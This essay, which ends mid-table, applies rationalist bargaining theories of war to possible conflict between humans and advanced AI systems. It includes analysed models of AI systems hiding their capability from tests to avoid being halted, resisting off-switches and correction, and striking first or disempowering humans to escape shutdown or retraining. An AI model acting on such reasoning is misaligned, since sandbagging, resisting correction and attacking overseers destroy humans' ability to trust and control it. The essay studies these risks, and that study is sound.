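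Powell reports that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Long civil wars continue even though both sides usually live in the country they are destroying and, as Fearon observed, tend to know each other's strength and determination fairly well after a few years. Powell concludes that hidden information cannot explain these long wars, and looks for the explanation in promises that the sides cannot trust each other to keep.

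### Whether human history is a fair sample for AI

Of the points above, only the existence of a better deal than war follows from costs alone. How often rivals find that deal depends on the rivals and their circumstances, so a forecaster who applies the human rate to AI has to assume that the relevant circumstances are similar.

Nuclear deterrence relies on human leaders wanting to protect their own lives, their families and their cities. Even if nuclear weapons have kept the peace, the same threat might have little effect on an AI system with backups elsewhere, and a large effect on one that depends on a few large data centres. The history of human wars contains no evidence about either kind of system.

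Angell's argument depends on conquerors being unable to carry off a country's wealth. If AGI lets them do so, as *AGI and War* suggests it could, the Ottoman case might be a better guide than Alsace. The findings on trade might not hold for a similar reason. They come from countries that need each other's goods and workers, but an AI system that could make everything it needed would lose little by ending trade with humans.

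Another difference is how fast power shifts. The balance of power between states usually changes over decades, because populations and economies grow slowly, so negotiators have time to adjust. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to change much faster. If rapid shifts in power cause wars, as Powell argues, then the human record comes mostly from conditions safer than those AI would create. States can also judge their chances from a long history of earlier wars, but nobody has fought a war against an advanced AI system.

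Human peace also depends on institutions that AI systems might not share. The groups that Fearon and Laitin studied could punish their own members, partly because they knew who had done what. Braumoeller found that international orders, such as the one the great powers built after the Napoleonic Wars, strongly affect how often conflicts start. But he also argued, according to Law & Liberty, that such orders make conflict with outsiders more likely. AI systems with legal rights and property, as Barnett imagines them, might count as insiders, while systems that humans keep under guard or that work for a rival bloc might count as outsiders.

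A rate of 1 in 2,000 is also hard to apply to AI systems, because it describes many small rivalries, most of which have little to do with one another. Thousands of copies of one AI system, by contrast, would tend to make the same mistake at the same time. And if a single dispute decided who controlled the world's resources, a low average rate of violence across ordinary disputes would be little reassurance.

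Some differences between AI systems and human leaders make AI look less dangerous. Human leaders have gone to war out of anger, on bad intelligence, or at little risk to themselves, and AI systems might do so less often. Some AI systems might also be more open to inspection than governments have been, though the historical record can't show how many wars such openness would have prevented. The evidence from long civil wars is harder to dismiss. If those wars continue because neither side can trust the other's promises, the problem doesn't depend on having a body or feeling anger, and AI systems that couldn't commit themselves to keeping their promises could face it too.

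## War from hidden strength and hidden resolve

Hidden information can explain why two sides that would both gain from a settlement start fighting, though it may not explain well why some wars last ten years. Some of a side's private information is about its strength, such as the quality of its troops, and affects p. The rest is about its resolve, or willingness to fight, which depends on how much the costs of war matter to it relative to what it could win.

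### Asking for more at the risk of a refusal

In Fearon's model, A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A knew B's cost of war, it would demand p + c_B, and there would be no war. Fearon also works out what happens when A doesn't know that cost.

Now say that A has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5) and a cost of 0.1, and that both sides know this. B's cost, c_B, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, and only B knows it. War is worth 0.5 − c_B to B, so B will accept any demand x up to 0.5 + c_B.

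A could play safe by demanding 0.5, which B would accept whatever its cost. If A demands 0.6 instead, it gets more whenever B gives way, but B will fight if its cost is below 0.1, and there is a 25 percent chance of that. War is worth 0.4 to A, so A's options look like this:

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
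| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.500 |

A does best by demanding 0.65, and war follows 37.5 percent of the time. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off.

In every one of these cases, there is a deal that both sides would prefer to war. If B's cost is 0.05, for example, any x between 0.4 and 0.55 is such a deal. But A demands 0.65, so B fights, and A and B end up with 0.4 and 0.45 on average. Given what A knew, no other demand had a better average result, so a more intelligent A with the same information would also have demanded 0.65.

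The chance of war has a simple general form. Let c_max be B's highest possible cost, and let y be the amount by which A's demand exceeds p. B fights if its cost is below y, which has a probability of y/c_max. Suppose A raises its demand by a tiny amount e. With probability 1 − y/c_max, B gives way anyway and A gains e. With probability e/c_max, the increase is what makes B fight, and A gets p − c_A instead of p + y, a loss of y + c_A. A should keep raising its demand until the expected gain and loss are equal:

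1 − y/c_max = (y + c_A)/c_max, which gives y = (c_max − c_A)/2.

Dividing y by c_max gives the chance of war:

(1 − c_A/c_max)/2.

With c_A at 0.1 and c_max at 0.4, the chance of war is 37.5 percent. It is close to one half if c_A is close to zero. If c_A is as high as c_max, A plays safe and there is no war. Fearon proves that, for a much wider range of beliefs about B's cost, some risk of war remains whenever A's cost is small enough.

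The formula depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves the chance of war unchanged. If A's cost is 0.2 and B's is anything up to 0.8, B is more willing to give way, but A responds by demanding 0.8, and war still occurs 37.5 percent of the time. This weakens the case that AI systems would keep the peace because war between them would be very destructive.

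The result holds in this model but is not a general law. Even here, it fails once costs are so high that A would demand the whole prize, because A can't demand more. The result also depends on how costs rise. If both sides' costs rise by a known 0.1 instead of doubling, the chance of war falls to 12.5 percent, because A is no less certain about B than before but has more to lose from a wrong guess.

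Higher costs also make war less likely when B is hiding its strength rather than its costs. Slantchev and Tarar analyse a model of this kind in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and B wins with a probability of 0.6 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. A strong B won't accept less than 0.5, but a weak B will accept 0.3. If A offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If A offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 if B is weak, but if B is strong the two go to war, which is worth 0.3 to A. A does better with the low offer if it thinks B is less than 50 percent likely to be strong. If both sides' costs double, that threshold falls to about 33 percent, so A risks war in fewer situations.

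### Why talk does not settle it

A has little reason to believe what B says about its own cost of war. If A demanded less whenever B claimed a low cost, B would make that claim whatever its cost was, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that if B loses nothing by making an announcement and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A will make the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war will be the same as if B had kept quiet. He allows that this could change if the two sides meet often enough in similar disputes for B to build a reputation. That might help AI systems that trade with each other every day, but it would not help in a single struggle for control of the world.

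Fearon uses the weeks before the First World War to illustrate the problem. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia had reason to issue them even if it would not fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

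Germany also hid how firmly it backed Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not want his country to look like the aggressor, which might have lost him support at home and turned British opinion against Germany. Because Germany was so guarded, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

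A side may also be unable to reveal its strength without losing some of it. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war. The Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about how far its army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said so. States rarely publish their war plans, because an enemy that knows them can prepare. Similarly, an AI system that could shut down a power grid through an unknown software flaw could prove this by describing the flaw, but the grid's operators would then repair it.

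A side can show its strength or resolve through a costly signal, which is an action that a weaker or less resolute side would not want to copy. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. Suppose B values war at 0.45 if it is resolute and at 0.1 if it is not. A will concede 0.5 to B if B has mobilised its army and 0.4 if it has not, but mobilising carries a 30 percent chance of starting a war by itself. A resolute B gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.485 on average by mobilising, which is better than fighting for 0.45 or accepting 0.4. An irresolute B would get only 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38 by mobilising, so it accepts 0.4 instead, and A can tell from B's choice whether B is resolute.

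The signal works only because it is dangerous. In this example, it helps if A would otherwise have offered 0.4 to everyone, because a resolute B would certainly have fought. If A would otherwise have offered 0.5 to everyone, there would have been no war, so the signal adds a risk. Fearon concludes that costly signals don't generally remove the danger of miscalculation and may even increase it.

### Whether two optimists can both choose to fight

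The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. This explanation is known as mutual optimism, and the two people each sure of winning the $100 were an extreme case of it. Fearon objected that war doesn't require such disagreement. A and B in the first example agree about p and still fight 37.5 percent of the time. He also objected that Blainey attributed the disagreement largely to moods and evasions, and so hadn't explained how rational leaders could disagree about strength.

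In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) go further and argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war among rational leaders. Their argument relies on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They illustrate the argument with a bet. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. If either declines, nothing happens.

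Alice might think that a 4 is good enough to play, because it beats half of Bob's possible rolls and loses to only two. But Bob will reason the same way and decline with a 3 or less. So if Bob agrees to play, he has at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can't win. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob works this out too, and now a 5 can't win either. That leaves only the 6s, and two players with 6s would tie and lose their fees. So neither should play, whatever they roll.

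Fey and Ramsay apply this to two countries that each have a favorable secret report about their own army. Each country's willingness to fight suggests to the other that it has probably had a favorable report too, so each should lower its estimate of its chances of winning until both prefer to settle. They show that this still holds for some leaders who reason imperfectly, such as those who take certain information at face value.

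Slantchev and Tarar object that in this framework either side can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. A country under attack can't stop the war by declining to take part, the way Alice can stop the bet. In the *Online Appendix* to their article (2010), they also trace the peaceful result to a second assumption, that the two sides' actions during the crisis don't affect the terms of a settlement. In their own model, war happens only when both sides are optimistic. A thinks B is probably weak and makes a low offer, and B knows it is strong and refuses. Neither wants war for its own sake, but A's optimism leads it to risk war in the hope of better terms.

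Fey and Ramsay (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that in models where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, only B has private information, so B's "optimism" is just its knowledge that it is strong. This part of the dispute seems to be largely about the definition of mutual optimism, since Fey and Ramsay never denied that private information matters for war.

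Very capable AI systems should be good at the reasoning that stops Alice and Bob from betting, and may be better at it than people. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders facing a stubborn opponent lowered their estimate of their own chance of winning, though leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. So AI systems might avoid some wars that humans would have entered by mistake. But their reasoning would not remove the gamble in the first example, because A's demand there was already its best choice.

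### Misjudging the odds between humans and AI

Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war, partly because the odds would be hard to estimate. Tests of AI capability are unreliable, and a score on a multiple-choice exam doesn't translate into a chance of victory. There have been no wars between humans and AI to learn from. Developers can't foresee how their systems will pursue a goal, and the systems may behave unexpectedly in new situations. A war might also be fought over information and computer networks, at speeds humans can't follow, against an enemy that chemical and biological weapons may not affect.

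Goldstein recognises that both sides may find the odds of winning a war hard to estimate and still agree on them. If neither side can tell whether humans have a 30 or a 70 percent chance of winning, both may settle on 50 percent and divide the prize accordingly. He therefore adds reasons why their estimates might differ: humans and AI may analyse data in very different ways, humans are likely to be overconfident, and bluffing will have more effect when so little is known about AI capabilities.

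The lack of past wars affects both sides equally, so it can't produce disagreement by itself, but it does remove evidence that might have brought their estimates together. Poor capability tests are a problem mainly if the AI system knows more about its own abilities than the tests show. It may well know more about its plans, but a system that has never fought a war could also be wrong about how it would perform. The papers on flawed tests that Goldstein cites date from 2023 and 2024, and better tests could remove part of the problem. Even a perfect test of programming skill, though, would be little help in predicting the outcome of a war.

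The opacity of AI systems is a better reason to expect trouble, because humans cannot read an AI system's intentions from its workings, while the system may have learned a great deal about human governments from what people have written. It could also hide its resolve. If humans don't know whether a system has backup copies elsewhere, they don't know how much it would lose by fighting. In the first example, this widens the range of possible costs. With c_A at 0.1, raising c_max from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the chance of war from 37.5 to about 44 percent.

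Different ways of reasoning could produce disagreement, but this fits badly with Goldstein's assumption that both parties act more or less rationally. Under the standard definition of rationality, which Fearon takes from the economist John Harsanyi, two rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate. Goldstein also cites Fey and Ramsay to support the view that an overconfident side will refuse reasonable offers, but their article argues that rational leaders would not go to war through mutual optimism. Goldstein's point still holds for imperfect reasoners, including human governments.

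The same is true of overconfidence, which may be the most serious of his reasons. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so that humans would certainly win. If the total cost of war is 0.2 and humans put their chance of winning at 100 percent, no deal will look acceptable to both sides once the AI system gives itself more than a 20 percent chance of winning. Humans who are certain of victory may not think of making an offer at all.

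Much of this would not apply between two AI systems. They would act at similar speeds and be vulnerable to similar weapons. If developers had trained them on similar data by similar methods, they would probably weigh evidence alike. Human overconfidence would matter only if humans made the decisions. The systems would still have no past wars between them to learn from, and each might find the other as hard to understand as people do, unless they could verify each other's claims by examining code. Each could also be hiding computing power, allies or knowledge of the other's weak points, and would have a reason to bluff. Even two copies of one system would be in the position of A and B if they had run separately and learned different things.

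### An AI system that hides its strength

Goldstein's remedies include closer monitoring of AI capabilities. One difficulty, according to Mohseni, is that even an aligned AI system may have reason to look weaker than it is.

In this model, a system is either highly capable or not, and either aligned or misaligned. Humans test its capability but can't observe its alignment, and then they halt it or let it continue. A highly capable system can pretend to be weak at some loss to itself, and the test may expose the pretence.

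Suppose one system in five is highly capable, and half of all systems are misaligned. Letting a weak system continue is worth 10 to humans. Letting a capable one continue is worth 20 if it is aligned and −40 if it is not, which averages −10, so humans will halt any system they know to be capable. Continuing is worth 1 to the system, pretending to be weak subtracts 0.1 whether or not it is caught, and the test catches half of all pretenders. A capable system that performs honestly is halted and gets 0, while one that pretends gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. An aligned system has even more reason to pretend, because it knows that humans would benefit from letting it continue.

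So every highly capable system pretends to be weak, and a weak result no longer shows that a system is weak. Humans now gain 7 on average, instead of the 8 they would have gained from honest results, but they still do better by letting apparently weak systems continue than by halting everything.

Mohseni proves the result under several conditions:

- Capability and alignment are independent, so that knowing one gives no clue about the other.
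- Humans would halt a system that they knew to be highly capable.
- Highly capable systems are not too common. In the example, they can make up at most two-thirds of all systems, because beyond that humans would stop trusting a weak result.
- The cost of pretending is less than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection.

The proof also covers only equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. Under these conditions, catching a system hiding its capability is not evidence that it is misaligned. Mohseni notes that researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, though this shows only that models can do so, not that they have the incentives in the example.

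Developers might be able to change the last condition. Mohseni's aligned system cares about human welfare but has no separate objection to deceiving people. If developers could give aligned systems a strong enough aversion to deception, those systems would no longer find it worthwhile to hide their capability, and hidden capability would then be a sign of misalignment. Mohseni advises humans not to base the decision to halt a system on its capability alone, since such a rule gives every capable system a reason to hide its capability.

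The concealment in this model could contribute to a war, although the model itself does not include one. Humans who mistake a strong system for a weak one will offer terms that a weak system would accept, as A does when it offers a strong B only 0.3. The strong system may prefer to fight.

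## War from promises that will not be kept

Two sides can go to war even if neither is hiding anything from the other. A deal that both prefer to war still fails if one side will later have a reason to break it and nothing can stop that side. This is called a commitment problem, and some commitment problems persist even when war becomes much more costly.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

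Suppose A and B are to share a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value next year's prize at 0.9 today. A war this year would decide who gets both prizes, and it would cost each side 0.1. B has an 80 percent chance of winning now but will have only a 20 percent chance next year, because A is growing.

The two prizes together are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 today, so war now is worth 0.8 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.42 to B. If B keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year, a war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B, so B will accept an offer of 0.1 from A, which is worth 0.09 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.09 to B, less than the 1.42 from war now, so B attacks.

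A binding promise would have prevented the war, which is worth only 0.2 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 0.28 to A. If A could bind itself to give B all of this year's prize and half of next year's, B would get 1.45 and A would get 0.45. But B can work out today that A would not settle for half next year, because A could then get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting.

A smaller decline does not lead to war. If B's chance of winning falls only to 60 percent, A has to leave B 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 next year. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 to B, slightly more than the 1.42 it expects from war.

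To see what matters in general, let p_1 and p_2 be A's chance of winning this year and next year, and let δ be the discount factor. B attacks if

δ(p_2 − p_1) > p_1 + c_B(1 − δ).

The left side is what B loses next year because of A's rise. On the right, p_1 is the most that A can give B this year beyond the share B could expect to win by fighting. The last term, which is usually small, is what B saves by delaying the cost of a war. In the example, the left side is 0.54 and the right side is 0.21.

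The cost of war hardly matters in this formula. If both sides' costs double to 0.2, B still attacks, because war now is worth 1.32 to B and peace is worth only 1.00. The higher cost lowers the value of peace too, because it weakens B's threat to fight next year.

This depends on Fearon's assumption that the rising side sets the terms once it is stronger. Powell lets the declining side keep everything its rival couldn't gain by force. B could then get up to 0.3 next year, and peace would be worth up to 1.27, which is still less than the 1.42 from war. If the costs of war doubled, however, peace would be worth up to 1.36 and war only 1.32. So higher costs can avert a preventive war, but only if the declining side keeps enough bargaining power after its decline.

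Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down if the amount one side can secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than a war would destroy. In the first example, A can secure 0.28 by fighting this year, or 0.7 by fighting next year, which is worth 0.63 today. The increase is 0.35, while the war would destroy only 0.2.

### What declining states fear

B attacks because it expects a bad peace, not because it expects A to attack later. Fearon illustrates this with the war over Kuwait in 1991. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil.

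Germany's fear of Russia's growth before 1914 fits the same pattern. To remove that fear, Russia would have had to promise to hold back in the Balkans for years, and once it was stronger it would have had little reason to keep that promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war.

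Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this theory explains how wars start but not how they end. By their count, 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without a total military victory. They ask how the commitment problem could have caused a war if the two sides could make peace while the problem remained. In their model, both sides want to settle quickly, so neither can credibly threaten a war long enough to deter a surprise attack. Fighting then destroys resources until a peace can hold, and by then both sides may be worse off than before the war.

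A war can also remove the commitment problem by destroying whatever was making the rival stronger. Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop a shift in power and did not need to conquer Iraq to do so. A strike on data centres could have the same purpose.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares states that could gain from a surprise attack to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

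Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. A will leave B alone only if its share is at least p_f − c_A. B will leave A alone only if A's share is at most p_s + c_B. No share can satisfy both if

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each wins 65 percent of the time if it strikes first and 35 percent if it strikes second, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. An equal split gives each side 0.5, but a surprise attack is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55. Each side would therefore need at least 0.55 to leave the other alone, which adds up to more than the whole prize. If both attacked at once with even odds, each could expect only 0.4, so both would prefer the equal split if they could trust each other to keep to it.

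Here a higher cost of war directly helps keep the peace. If war cost each side 0.2, a surprise attack would be worth 0.45 and the equal split would hold.

According to Powell, this is also a problem of shifting power, because a side that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first and so lowers its own odds of winning.

Fearon knows of no leaders who reasoned that the advantage of striking first made every settlement hopeless. European leaders in 1914 seem to have held extreme views about that advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other causes of war worse by leaving fewer deals that can hold. Leventoğlu and Slantchev add that a surprise attack often fails to decide a war. Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor in 1941, and Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973,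 but neither attack decided the war.

### Prizes that make the winner stronger

In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war. Fearon suggests that both countries clearly wanted to avoid the war, and that it may have happened partly because Stalin could not credibly promise to demand nothing more.

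But a prize of this kind does not always lead to war. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which the two sides never fight if each small concession only slightly changes their odds of winning a war.

Suppose a territory yields 1 every year forever, so that with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 10 today. A and B hold half each, A's chance of winning a war always equals the share it holds, and war would cost B 1. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. Now A demands another hundredth of the territory. If B gives way, it gets 0.49 this year, and next year fighting will be worth 0.49 × 10 − 1 = 3.9, or 3.51 today. That adds up to 4, so B has no reason to fight. A can repeat this demand every year. After 40 years B has a tenth of the territory left, war is worth nothing to it, and A can take the rest without fighting.

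War becomes possible when a small concession suddenly changes the odds of winning, as the loss of a mountain pass might. If the side making demands also sets the terms, and both sides care enough about the future, a sudden jump of any size can be enough for war. If the side giving way sets the terms, Powell finds that the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

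### Prizes that cannot be split, and peace that costs too much

Two states could draw lots for a prize that can't be divided, such as the throne of Spain (an example that Fearon doesn't find wholly convincing), but the loser would still have an army and could break its promise to accept the result. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and state A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.1. If A loses the draw, it can accept nothing or fight for an expected gain of 0.5. Powell compares the draw to arbitration between two firms, which saves them legal costs only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

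The cost of arming to keep the peace, which could make fighting worthwhile for the two people with $100, also worried President Eisenhower. In 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that he feared the expense of deterring the Soviet Union, if it went on indefinitely, would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The country would then have to consider whether to start a war at the best moment it could choose. He apparently believed that deterrence would work but doubted that the country could afford it for ever.

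Humans who had to guard powerful AI systems indefinitely might similarly have to keep paying for monitoring and for computing power they were afraid to use. A cheaper way of keeping such systems in check would then make war less likely, even if it made neither side stronger.

### AI as a rising power

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect AI systems to keep gaining power relative to humans. Research on scaling laws has found that language models' prediction errors fall by a predictable amount each time developers multiply the data or computing power used in training. Developers have a financial incentive to keep doing this. Some abilities may also appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems that help build better AI systems could speed up progress further.

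A sudden gain is particularly dangerous because the declining side has less time to build strength, find allies or negotiate. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who lists earlier jumps in power that made war more likely, including Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904.

However, Goldstein's evidence is about capability, while the bargaining model is about the chance of winning a war. Even if the length of the programming tasks that AI systems could complete were doubling every few months, that would show how quickly they were improving at programming but wouldn't measure their military power. An AI side might also need weapons factories, power stations and chips, which take time to build, so its chance of winning could rise much more slowly than its test scores.

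It could also rise more suddenly. Suppose an attack on a military computer network has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A system that succeeds at each step 50 percent of the time will complete the attack about 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, it completes the attack 11 percent of the time, and at 90 percent, 35 percent of the time. Steady improvement in each skill can therefore produce a late jump in the attack's chance of success.

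If AI is the rising side, humans have a reason to attack early. Goldstein points out that an AI system that expected this might attack first. How much it could gain by surprise would depend partly on its hardware. If it ran in one data centre, humans might destroy it in a single strike, so both sides would have a strong reason to move first. If it had copies in many places, a surprise attack on it would be less useful, but it might still gain a great deal by surprising humans.

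Humans who believed that AI systems would always be docile could fail to make them a reasonable offer, but they would also have no reason to start a preventive war, because they wouldn't expect to lose power. Both dangers could still arise in turn if humans ignored the growth of AI for years and then suddenly became alarmed. Similar reasoning applies to war between states over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival, but that they might risk even nuclear war if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves.

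### Self-improvement and off-switches

An AI system would probably want to improve itself, for the same reason it would want more resources. Humans might want to prevent this because it would make the system stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the system.

That seems too pessimistic, because in Fearon's model of territory, two sides can bargain over small shifts without going to war. Humans could allow one modest improvement at a time and test its effects before allowing the next. But an improvement that looks modest may turn out to be like the mountain pass, and humans might not find out until the system has it. Even if every step is small, humans could end up like B, giving way each year because no single concession is worth a war.

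An off-switch is harder to introduce in small steps. A switch could be built to work only some of the time, but it would do little to reassure the humans relying on it. If an AI system has a 40 percent chance of winning a war and accepts a switch that reliably disables it, its chance immediately falls to almost zero. Humans are now the side gaining power, and the system has to trust them to use the switch only as agreed.

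Mohseni finds that oversight becomes harder for an AI system to accept the better it works. In this model, humans value their ability to correct the system, but a correction stops the system from achieving its goal. When the system has nearly all the bargaining power, it leaves humans in control only if its alignment α is at least

ρg/(ρg + c).

Here ρ is the chance that humans with full control will correct the system, g is the value of its goal under the agreement, and c is the weight that humans put on control. If g is 0.8 and c is 0.4, the system needs an alignment of 0.5 when ρ is 0.5, and about 0.67 when humans are certain to correct it (ρ = 1).

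The result depends on the assumption that correction only sets back the system's own goal. If developers could build a system whose goal included accepting correction, they and the system would have much less to bargain over.

### Halting AI when both sides would gain by continuing

Humans might respond to a loss of power without violence. Mohseni considers a case where humans can halt the development of more capable AI that no longer depends on them. If they halt it, the present agreement continues. If they don't, the two sides make a new agreement that reflects the AI system's greater power.

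Humans halt development if they expect the new agreement to be worse for them than the present one. They may do this even when another division of the future gains would leave both sides better off. The AI system can't credibly promise that division, because once it is stronger it will be able to demand more. Mohseni proves that if the system could bind itself in advance, humans would halt development only when no division would leave both sides better off.

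In the paper's numerical example, human welfare runs from 0 to nearly 1. When the system has an alignment of 0.8, the present agreement gives humans all the resources and a welfare of 0.95. More advanced AI would make those resources so much more productive that humans could have the same welfare with only 30 percent of them. If they kept 40 percent, they would have a welfare of 0.98, and the system would have far more for its own goal than it has now. But if humans go ahead and bargaining then fails, their welfare falls to 0.13. They may well halt because that loss would be much larger than the possible gain of 0.03.

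Mohseni then varied how independent and how strong in bargaining the future system would be, and recorded how often humans would halt development to the loss of both sides:

| Alignment of the AI system | Combinations with a wasteful halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | none |

These percentages depend on which combinations Mohseni chose to include, so they are not probabilities. Moderate alignment makes wasteful halts more common because a moderately aligned system treats humans well while it is weak, which gives humans more to lose when it becomes strong. Preventing all such halts requires very high alignment partly because of how much the future system can produce in this example.

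When alignment is 0.8, most of the waste falls on the AI system. Humans who halt development keep a welfare of 0.95 and give up at most another 0.05, so people who care only about human welfare might consider that a small loss in exchange for safety. The model also assumes that halting works. If the system could resist, humans would have to use force to stop it, and the halt could turn into a preventive war.

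A promise from the AI system would be worth most to humans if they obtained it early. Mohseni points out that terms agreed later will reflect the system's bargaining power at that time, and that any technical or legal means of enforcing the promise has to work against a system that may have learned to outwit the enforcers.

### How slow is slow enough

A side can tolerate less decline in its chance of winning when more of the future is at stake. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year forever, again with a discount factor of 0.9, and B has an 80 percent chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.1. If A sets the terms each year, B would accept a fall of about 2 percentage points in the next year but would attack to prevent a larger one. A fall from 80 to 20 percent could therefore pass peacefully if it took 30 years, at 2 points a year, but B would attack if it took three years,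 at 20 points a year.

This limit is much stricter than in the two-year example, where B could accept a fall of about 23 points, because B is now protecting its share of all future prizes instead of just one. Caring more about the future makes the limit stricter still. With a discount factor of 0.99, B would accept a fall of only about 0.2 points in the next year. Patience therefore gives the declining side more reason to fight, although it often helps people cooperate in other situations.

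Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. A rising AI system might gain from such a limit. In the two-year example, A gets 0.28 from the war. If A could hold back its growth so that B's chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, there would be no war and A would get at least 0.45. Fearon finds something similar in European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack it.

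Software could make this kind of compensation easier because an AI system can share an improved method with a rival and still use it, whereas a state that gives away a province loses it. Two AI systems of similar design might keep their strength roughly equal in this way. Sharing methods would be less useful to humans, who would need other AI systems to apply them and would have to trust those systems in a war.

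Fast growth doesn't threaten peace if both sides grow at the same rate. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. If A's strength rises from 1 to 10 while B's rises from 4 to 40, A's chance stays at 20 percent. So if two AI developers make similar progress, their systems might have less reason to fight each other than to fight humans.

The two systems would also have to improve at about the same time. If they took turns pulling ahead, each would sometimes have an 80 percent chance of winning a war and know that its rival's next upgrade would cut that chance to 20 percent. Although they would be equally strong on average over several years, whichever was ahead would have a reason to attack before its rival's next upgrade.

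## Whether AI systems could bind themselves to agreements

A government can't show a rival everything its leaders know or guarantee what its successors will do in ten years. An AI system might be able to do both. Because it is software, another party could in principle read it, run a copy and check that it will do what it has promised. This is the main reason to expect AI systems to keep the peace better than states do, though some ways of making promises credible existed long before computers.

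### Trade and contracts

Repeated dealings can make a promise credible without any new technology. In the arming game from the first section, each side gets 3 if both disarm and 1 if both arm, while a side that arms alone gets 4. Suppose A and B play this game every year, and each disarms until the other arms, then arms for ever. If A keeps its word, it gets 3 every year. If it cheats, it gets 4 once and 1 every year after that. With a discount factor of δ, A does better by keeping its word if

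3/(1 − δ) > 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ > 1/3.

This works only if the victim can still retaliate, and a side that destroys its opponent has no retaliation to fear. But it does lose whatever it would have gained by trading with that opponent. If trade is worth g a year to A, starting this year, and an attack would bring A a one-off net gain of G, A keeps the peace if

g/(1 − δ) > G.

With a yearly gain from trade g of 0.1 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, present and future trade is worth 1 to A, so A would not attack for a gain of 0.5. If there is also a 20 percent chance each year that A will stop needing anything from B, the effective discount factor falls to 0.72, trade is worth only about 0.36, and A attacks.

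Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using the law to create this kind of trade. (Salib, Goldstein's co-author, is a law professor.) Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company can shut it down or retrain it whenever a better-aligned replacement is available, and the state would back the company if the system resisted. A misaligned system therefore has a reason to disempower humans first. In their model, each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The AI side's payoff comes first in each cell:

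| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
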